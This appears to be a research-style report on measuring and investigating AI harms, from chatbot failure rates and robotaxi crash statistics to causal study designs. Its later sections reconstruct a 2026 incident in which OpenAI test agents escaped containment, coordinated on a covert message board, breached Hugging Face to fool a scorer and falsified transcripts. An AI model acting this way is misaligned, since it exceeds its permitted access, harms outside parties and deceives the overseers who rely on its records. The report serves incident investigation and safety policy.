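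A yearly average also hides when the failure rate changed. If the assumed shares are right, chatbots failed 60 percent of the time until July 2025 and 8 percent from October, so the average of 33 percent describes neither period. The method treats a sharp rise followed by a recovery as a steady change, so a dangerous update could be released and reversed within a year without affecting the trajectory.

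### How two entries inflated a database count

Counting database entries instead would have suggested that harm rose at least 5,000-fold in a year. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases that matched their question and to estimate how many harms each entry described. The estimates came to two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

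The 2024 entries were two individual suicides. The 12 entries for 2025 included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event. Two of the composite entries account for nearly the whole increase. One concerned chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms. The other concerned OpenAI's published estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The database count therefore jumped because OpenAI published an estimate, although the estimate described users in distress and not harmful responses.

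The OECD's monitor had a similar problem. Matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed composite entries and duplicates, they were left with one case in 2024 and three in 2025, which involved four harms. Duplicates are common in the monitor partly because its software groups articles within a four-day window. When a death leads to a lawsuit months later, the software may record the lawsuit as a new event.

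Four harms is a valid minimum for 2025, but it is a millionth of the main estimate, so it barely affects that estimate. Private conversations rarely become news unless someone dies. For harms that arise in them, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies.

### When there are only a few reports

Even with accurate reports and known exposure, random variation can look like a trend. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a month and harms one person per million conversations, and the company receives reports of a fifth of those harms. The company should expect 2 reports a month. If an update doubles the harm rate, it should expect 4, but it could also receive 4 in a month by chance when the rate hasn't changed.

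If the harms occur independently of one another, the number of reports follows the Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* reports in a month is:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

If a harm averages 2 reports a month, about 14 percent of months will have 4 or more, so roughly one ordinary month in seven will look as if the harm rate has doubled. A company that tracks 50 such harms should expect about 7 of these false signals every month.

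If every harm were reported to the company, it would receive 10 reports in an ordinary month and 20 in a month after the update. An ordinary month would have 20 or more reports by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time, or once in 24 years.

Full reporting also makes a real change easier to detect. A company that hears of a fifth of harms could investigate whenever it receives at least 5 reports in a month, and one that hears of all harms could investigate at 16 or more. Both would have a false alarm in about 5 percent of ordinary months. If the harm rate doubled, the first company would detect the change in 37 percent of months and the second in 84 percent.

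If only 20 percent of harms are reported, a company can add up five months of reports to get the same expected numbers as one month of full reporting, but in that time the faulty update will have harmed about 50 more people than the old version would have. Real reports also arrive in clusters, because a single lawsuit or news story can prompt several at once, so the formula understates how often false alarms will occur.

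### When the system or its users change

Waiting for more data is less useful when the developer keeps changing the system. If the company in the example replaces its model every two months, it will receive an average of only 4 reports about each version before replacing it. It could pool reports from several versions to get a larger number, but the average might hide one bad version among several good ones. If the company records which version produced each incident, an analyst can at least look for a jump in incidents after an update.

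ChatGPT has changed considerably since OpenAI published its figures on suicidal conversations. By May 2026 its default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), and OpenAI had added short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In tests that spread the signs of suicide or self-harm over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent. These are new tests of a different kind of situation, and OpenAI did not update its 0.15 percent estimate, so the 2026 results cannot simply extend the comparison between 2024 and 2025.

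A single model can also give subtly or even vastly different outputs for the same input, as Rao and colleagues note. An engineer who repeats a conversation that went wrong may get a harmless answer and wrongly conclude that someone has fixed the problem. Measuring a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts requires thousands of repetitions.

A system's harm rate can change when its users change, even if the model does not. A hypothetical chatbot might give a harmful answer in 50 of every 100,000 conversations with teenagers and 10 of every 100,000 with adults. If teenagers' share of conversations grows from 10 to 30 percent, the overall rate rises from 14 to 22 per 100,000, although the chatbot is no more dangerous to either group. Separate rates by age would reveal this, but companies do not always publish them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, for example, tracks how the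 languages of ChatGPT's users have changed since 2023, but counts only users over 18.

The categories of harm also change. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. An analyst who totals failures across all categories may then find more simply because the list is longer. Keeping the old list avoids this but lets it go out of date, and Sidhu and colleagues regard revising categories while keeping years comparable as an open problem. Reclassifying a sample of old cases under the new list is a partial remedy, because it shows how much of a rise comes from the change in definitions.

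### When attackers hide their attempts

Fraud and hacking are particularly hard to measure because exposure means the number of attempts, and attackers do not report failed ones. If fraudsters use AI to make 100,000 fake calls one year and deceive 100 people, then make a million calls the next year and deceive 200, the number of victims doubles but each call is only a fifth as likely to succeed. Police who know only the number of victims cannot tell whether people are getting better at spotting fake calls.

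Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem with investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but many victims would not know whether a scammer had used it. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5 percent of people who lose money to mass-market fraud complain to a public body or a consumer organisation. Nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, but they label the question unclassifiable because the data support only a best guess.

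Dividing the losses by the roughly 249 million American adults who use the internet would have produced a rate that mostly followed the trend in complaints, because that number barely changes from year to year. The rate would have shown the average person's risk of losing money, but not how well people resist a scam when they meet one.

They also abstained on cyberattacks against large financial firms. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The apparent fall probably reflects changes in who supplied data to Verizon. Nearly every recorded incident at these large firms was a successful breach, most likely because a firm that repels an attack has no reason to call in outside investigators.

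### Crashes per mile

Better data makes harm easier to measure in automated driving. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reported crashes per million miles. Their method assigns a 91 percent weight to "mitigating" for automated driving, compared with 58.6 percent for chatbots and self-harm.

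Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, shows the same pattern. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the company's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Yet its crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under 6 in 2026. Of Waymo's 186 crashes in the county in 2026 through early October, more than 80 percent caused no apparent injury, and in 82 the taxi was standing still.

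Waymo's own figures also allow a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes over the full distance, while human drivers would have had about 58.

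These comparisons require the same attention to reporting rates as the pharmacy's. Waymo must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, while drivers often don't tell the police about minor collisions. To account for this difference, researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the accounts of individual crashes. They found in *Rise of the machines* that only 22 percent of the reported crashes involving highly automated vehicles were serious enough that a reasonable person would, or might, have told the police. An analyst who compared all of Waymo's reports with police records would therefore make its cars look several times worse than they are.

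Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower, though the gap would be smaller.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so the IIHS study is valuable as an outside check, though it relied on Waymo's mileage figures. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's later data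 from 21 million miles there show far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

A small sample can also make a company look safer than it is. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 over the 67 million miles Waymo drove, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. In Atlanta, they would have had only about 2 over 8.6 million miles, so even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would have a perfect record about 15 percent of the time.

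Much of this analysis is possible only because Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive. No national rule requires other companies to do the same, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS has complained that patchwork data make crash rates difficult to compare accurately. Waymo's totals also cover years in which its software changed, so they are less informative about the version on the road today.

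Even a crash rate per mile depends on which miles are counted. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. An empty taxi can still hit a pedestrian, so a city concerned about pedestrians should count every mile. Someone deciding between a robotaxi and driving might also want to count crashes on the empty trip to the pick-up point. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger on board, still well below the human rate.

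## Finding the cause of a harm

It is often unclear whether a chatbot contributed to a harm at all, whereas nobody doubts that a Waymo car was involved when it hits someone. If a man who talked to a chatbot every night takes his own life, his family will want to know whether the conversations played a part, and they cannot learn that from a harm rate.

To find out whether chatbots make suicide more common across the population, a health ministry would have to compare large groups of people who use chatbots to different degrees. An engineer investigating why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer needs the record of that conversation and a chance to run the model again. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A chatbot could ease the distress of most of its users and still have encouraged one man to die, which a population comparison could miss. A complete log of that man's conversations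 would not show what he would have done without them.

### Background rates and reverse causation

Some users of any popular product will die by suicide in a given year. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and 15 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. Then 1,500 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot were harmless. Many of them would have written to it about their despair, so a journalist could find 50 harrowing transcripts from deaths the chatbot did not cause.

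The background rate can also hide a real effect. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5 percent, it would add 75 deaths to the yearly average of 1,500. But even without the chatbot, the total would vary by chance, falling between roughly 1,425 and 1,575 in 95 percent of years, so the ministry could easily miss the increase in a single year's figures.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users can't rule out reverse causation, because distressed people may seek out chatbots. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are depressed, and 20 percent of them use a chatbot every day, compared with 10 percent of the others. Then 40 of the 120 daily users are depressed (33 percent), compared with 160 of the other 880 people (18 percent). Daily users are nearly twice as likely to be depressed, even though the chatbot in this example has no effect on anyone's mood.

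Perlis and colleagues (2026) found a weaker association of this kind in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. They surveyed about 20,800 American adults in spring 2025, about a tenth of whom used generative AI every day. The odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms were about 30 percent higher for daily users. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and income, but they questioned people only once, so they could not tell whether the AI use or the symptoms came first. The finding justifies better studies, but it is weak evidence that chatbots cause depression.

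### Designs that separate cause from coincidence

A randomised trial deals with reverse causation. Researchers randomly choose who gets the chatbot, so distressed people are about equally common in both groups at the start, and any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the chatbot. Trials work well for common outcomes such as loneliness but badly for rare ones. Researchers would need more than 300,000 participants for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a chatbot had doubled a yearly suicide rate of 15 per 100,000. An ethics committee would also object to giving people a chatbot to test whether it increased deaths.

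A staggered release can serve as a substitute when a product reaches some places before others. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed where people got the product and subtract the change where people did not yet have it:

effect = (after − before, with the product) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose students at one university get a chatbot in September and students at another must wait a year. Over that year, the share of students in severe distress rises from 20 to 26 percent at the first university and from 21 to 25 percent at the second. The chatbot's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if distress would have risen equally at both universities without the chatbot, which researchers can partly check by comparing the trends at both in earlier years.

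Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this design in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, and they found that students' mental health worsened after it reached their college. ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, but a developer can still create a staggered comparison by giving an update to a random tenth of its users first. This would show whether the new version does more harm than the old one, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

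Researchers can also compare outcomes before and after a sudden change, such as OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. This is the weakest of these designs because other things change around the same time. For example, school terms begin soon after August and could affect teenagers' moods more than the model does. The comparison is more convincing if it includes a group that did not experience the change, such as users of another company's chatbot.

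### Trials of chatbots and mental health

The largest well-known trial of a general chatbot's social effects is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

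The voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had.

That last finding attracted the most attention, but the random assignment supports it least. Participants chose how long to talk, so reverse causation is again possible, since a person having a lonely month might have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

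A trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for treatment, had a clearer result. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group.

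The difference of 3.5 points is large for four weeks. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so part of the difference may reflect hope or attention that any new treatment would have provided. Clinicians also helped design Therabot, and staff supervised its conversations during the trial. The result is good evidence that a carefully built chatbot can help, but weak evidence about the effects on a teenager who talks alone with a chatbot character that agrees with everything.

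None of these studies was large enough to detect a change in suicides. The trials also measured averages, which could stay the same even if a chatbot helped many people a little and harmed a few badly. The best evidence on those few would come from the developers' staggered releases to millions of people, linked with later health records under strict privacy rules, but only the developers can arrange that.

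### How OpenAI found out about its own agents

Population studies are little help with a failure that happens only once. After OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, investigators had to work out from records what the agents had done, why they had done it and why nobody had stopped them.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Several more come from the company's longer technical report, as reported in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

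| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the company had not allowed |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents brings down an internal service; OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt, OpenAI runs its security tests again |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
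| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and notifies Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
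| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

OpenAI disclosed quickly once it knew, but nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the alert. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they treated the outage mainly as a security fault, repaired it and let the tests resume. The repair wiped the message board, but the agents soon built another.

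The delay also mattered after the breach. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, OpenAI's agents were still running and had turned to its own internal networks. If OpenAI had recognised the agents on 16 July, it could have stopped them three days sooner.

### Six days on site

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised questions about the data, the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all between 29 July and 16 August.

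For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) received about 1,300 transcripts showing the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not tell how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they took part in the attack. The investigators could then estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

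They also corrected an early belief about the agents' motive. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* said the agents' goal was to steal solutions to the test, and most other accounts agreed. But the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, and they expected the automatic scorer to fail them for getting the answer another way, though it never checked for this. The agents seem to have entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

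A developer's choice of countermeasure depends on what they think caused the behavior. If they thought the agents were trying to get the answers, they would hide the answers better, but this would not have changed how these agents behaved, because they already had the answers. Knowing that impossible tasks set off the search, a developer can instead remove those tasks or give an agent credit for reporting that it is stuck.

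### How far the records can be trusted

The agents had good reason to tamper with the evidence because they believed the scorer would read it. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately made the record show a different action from the one it took. These were small experiments and easy to spot. The researchers saw no successful attempt to erase a record afterwards but could not rule one out.

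OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to systems that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they could not check because the transcripts they received did not cover that last stage.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a computer had restarted, and none had times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors, and estimated from this that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. That is enough to describe what most agents did, though the rest could contain something unusual.

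The investigators' own tools were another weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). Nobody could read them all, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that took time to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

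In one case, an agent in the incident submitted a malicious change under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysis agents had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. A future inquiry could reduce the problem by using models from several developers and having people read a random sample of transcripts in full.

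### What the inquiry left open

OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators answered seven agreed questions, including which models were involved, how the agents collaborated and whether they hid what they did. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the incident and its planned repairs.

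METR had published its own proposal for such inquiries a month earlier. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish the extent and character of the misbehaviour, then trace it to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's repairs would address them. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days, in which they did most of the first part but could do little of the rest.

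Soon after the incident, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders needed to know to judge it. The timeline now shows how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen warnings and how quickly it alerted the victim. They also asked what instructions the agents had, which is still only partly known. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited agents to one method for each task, but Forlini notes that OpenAI's report does not give the exact prompt. Without it, other developers cannot easily tell whether changing the wording would have made a difference.

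### Was it independent?

The objection is that OpenAI controlled too much. It set the dates, could remove any non-public information from the published report, and will decide whether to invite the same people again. It limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. It also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used, which investigators looking for a root cause would examine next. Few people would consider a crash report independent if the aircraft's manufacturer had such powers over it.

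Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. On the first page of their report, they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They had negotiated the right to describe the terms of their access, so readers at least know what the restrictions were.

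The published findings embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that it did not use its powers to protect its reputation. The narrow scope is a more serious problem than the redactions, because honest investigators can tell readers that a passage is missing but cannot report on events they were never allowed to examine. Their report is therefore reliable on the agents' conduct during one week but contains almost nothing about whether OpenAI's managers acted reasonably.

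Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, using evidence from its own systems, which OpenAI did not control. It counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. When investigators can compare a developer's logs with a victim's, they don't have to rely entirely on either.

### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI's own inquiry, which it checked with the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers, covered more of what happened. OpenAI blamed four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also blamed its own failure to apply its usual safeguards to these tests and its staff's failure to pass on the early warnings.

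The evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the harm is fairly strong. OpenAI's models had never solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The hardest tasks probably also kept agents running longest, which gave them more time to find the board. If so, the tasks would still be part of the cause, but time limits might work almost as well as removing the tasks.

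The account of training is less certain. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It believes the communication began because it had trained agents to work in teams, and they kept communicating on tasks they were supposed to do alone. As in the population studies, two things that rise together may have a common cause. METR's proposal includes a better test, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. This may be very expensive for a large model.

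An easier way to find a cause is to change the conditions of a test and run it again. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. Because OpenAI changed the conditions itself, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation. The reduction may still not be enough when there are many agents. If 1 agent in 100 would attack, a batch of 20,000 contains about 200 attackers, and a 100-fold reduction leaves about 2. Those 2 could still matter, because in July a single agent set up the main message board that the others then joined.

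OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had not run this kind of monitor on the tests. The estimate is plausible but probably too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at catching this behaviour. A fairer trial would use an incident the monitor's designers had not seen.

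A failure like this one has no single root cause. It might not have happened if the tasks had been solvable, if the monitor had worked, or if two teams had talked in June. Investigators who stop at the first adequate explanation will miss easier ways to prevent the next failure. A company may also prefer blaming the model to blaming its own managers.

### What a sound investigation needs

Three sets of proposals from 2026 cover mostly the same topics. GovAI published seven recommendations in September, while METR's proposal focuses on the access that investigators need. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices ("super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes these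 practices as the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

| Need | Proposals | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved evidence | GovAI: specify what data developers must keep. Federal agencies: collect, retain and analyse evidence | Most records survived, with gaps and some falsified entries |
| Agents traceable to their operator | GovAI: require more reliable attribution | OpenAI made the connection four days after the victim's announcement |
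| Access | METR: run the models, read full transcripts, interview staff, search training data | Transcripts and staff, but training was out of scope |
| Independence | GovAI: require independent investigation of serious cases. METR: outsiders lead or review the work | OpenAI chose the investigators and the scope |
| Shared lessons | GovAI: require plans for repairs, check them and share lessons. Federal agencies: inform victims, government and public | Public reports, with no check on the repairs |

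GovAI's other three recommendations, on near misses, incidents before release and safe harbours, affect which cases reach an investigator at all.

Investigators can only use records that someone decided to keep. Amazon Web Services (2026), in slides on NIST's website, warns that its customers lack records such as prompts, model versions and traces of agents' decisions: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." If the complaints in the pharmacy case had arrived after the developer replaced the model in June, the engineers would have needed to know which version gave the wrong doses and to have a working copy of it.

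An agent's records need protection from the agent itself. A developer can send each entry immediately to a separate system where the agent can add entries but not alter existing ones. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* similarly notes that, in computer security generally, an attacker who controls the logging system can corrupt the evidence. Under the federal baseline it cites, logs stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Six months would have been long enough to compare the OpenAI team's observation in late May with the events of July.

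Longer storage conflicts with privacy, but a company that stores little may have to justify that choice to US prosecutors. In a memo on 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its AI did and what people told it to do. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors should also ask whether choosing "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store prompts and answers, was reasonable. The memo creates no new duty to keep records. A company could respond by keeping full logs of agents that spend money or change other people's systems, and deleting ordinary conversations much sooner. It would still need to stop deletion at the first sign of harm.

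**Tracing agents.** For several days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. As on DseWiki, a name that an agent gives itself proves little. A signature that the operator's network attaches and the agent cannot alter would be more reliable. The signature fails if the agent finds a way around the network, so developers also need logs they can search when a victim sends them a time and an address. The federal practices recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can send such information. Through such a channel, a query from Hugging Face might have reached the right team at OpenAI before OpenAI's own alert did.

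Transcripts show what an agent did, but to learn what would have changed its behaviour, investigators have to run the model again. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes the most useful experiments harder. One solution would be to let investigators run the model on computers with no outside connection while the developer's staff are present. Investigators also need to interview the people who ran the tests, because the agents' transcripts won't show why a warning in May went no further.

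An investigation's independence depends mostly on who chooses the investigators, sets the scope and approves the text. The developer's engineers can still do some of the work. They know its systems far better than outsiders do, and an inquiry that excluded them would be slow and prone to error. A law could give the main decisions to an outside body but let the developer redact trade secrets and dangerous technical details, with the outside body settling any disputes over redactions. A permanent investigation board could fill this role without waiting for an invitation. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules do not currently require any independent investigation.

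The law would also have to specify when an investigation is required. METR suggests that developers log all such incidents and examine the worst in depth. But severity is hard to judge early. What the OpenAI team saw in late May had apparently harmed nobody, so it might not have counted as a control incident under the NSA (2026) press release on the federal practices, which describes such incidents as having "real-world impacts". The practices themselves include events that affect no outside party. Under that broader definition, an agent's unpermitted internet access could have prompted a short inquiry in June, when two or three engineers might have been enough to conduct it.

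Lessons from one developer's investigation can help other developers, who are likely to have the same weaknesses. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from several large companies acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping test environments or covering their tracks. A competitor that learned that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat could search its own tests for such tasks the same day, without seeing any of OpenAI's secrets. Details of a software flaw, however, should first go privately to whoever maintains the software.

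Sharing a lesson does not ensure that anyone acts on it, so GovAI would have regulators confirm that each developer made the changes in its plan. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among its areas for future work. If responsibilities are unclear, an investigator may trace a failure to the way a developer's model and a deployer's website interact, then find that each company expects the other to fix it.

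## Choosing a countermeasure and checking that it works

Even after a complete investigation, someone still has to choose what to change. Instead of adding a form for units, the pharmacy chain could have shown parents a warning or told its pharmacists to check every dose. These options differ in who can apply them, how soon they work, whom they affect and how easily someone can undo them.

### What to change

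| What changes | Examples | Who can apply it | Speed | Precision | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Retrain it; withdraw a version | Developer | About a day to withdraw; weeks or more to retrain | Low, because every user gets the change | High if the developer keeps the old version |
| The product | Warnings; age limits; a form for units | Developer or deployer | Hours to weeks | Moderate, because it can apply to one feature or group | High |
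| Access | Suspend a user; restrict a feature | Developer or deployer | Minutes to days | High for one account, low for a whole feature | High, though users lose the service meanwhile |
| The surroundings | Patch software; train staff; detect fakes | Whoever runs the place where the harm occurs | Hours for a patch; months or years for new habits | High for a known weakness | Moderate: people can drop a procedure but not recover its cost |
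| The law | Orders; recalls; liability | Regulators, courts and legislators | Days for an urgent order; years for a statute | High for an order to one company, low for a statute | Low for a statute |

A company can use a quick, crude measure to limit the damage while its engineers work on a precise one. In 2026, Waymo restricted its robotaxis' freeway driving while it developed software to keep them out of construction zones, according to an NHTSA recall notice. The restriction also affected trips with no construction zone on the route, but Waymo could lift it once the software was ready.

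Changes to the surroundings work whichever AI system causes the harm. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its server is safer from everyone who might exploit that flaw, with or without AI. But the hospital has to pay for the repair, even though it did not build the model.

Legal measures can apply even to a company that refuses to act, and they can escalate. Stein and colleagues note that, for medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration can require new warning labels and, in extreme cases, take a product off the market.

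### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts responses by the stage at which they interrupt a harm. In its account, someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it in a way that could do damage. An initial harm follows, and then its wider impact. The paper uses "capability-modifying" for interventions in the first two stages, such as retraining a model, filtering its answers or suspending customers who break the rules.

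Interventions later in the chain are adaptation, which takes the spread of the capability as given and reduces the damage. Adaptation has three forms. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for example when a credible threat of prison deters a fraudster from imitating a son's voice. Defence stops the fraudster from succeeding if he does call, for example when a bank delays unusual transfers. Remedy limits the damage after the mother has paid, perhaps through a refund. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it discourages further crimes.

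The division is most useful for finding options people have overlooked. A government that thinks only about the voice-cloning tool may not consider what the bank could do. Bernardi and colleagues apply the division to election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but they do not assess whether the measures they list would work.

### Does changing the model work less well as capabilities spread?

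Bernardi and colleagues argue that it does, because more and more people can build or obtain a capable model. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Some of these developers will choose not to add safeguards, users can remove safeguards from models they download, and thieves can steal models that aren't available to download. Safeguards also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to a medical student as well as to a terrorist.

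A simple formula shows when the argument holds. Let *s* be the share of a harmful use that goes through models with a safeguard, *b* the share of this that the safeguard blocks, and *m* the share of blocked users who succeed with another tool instead. Then:

reduction in harm = *s* × *b* × (1 − *m*)

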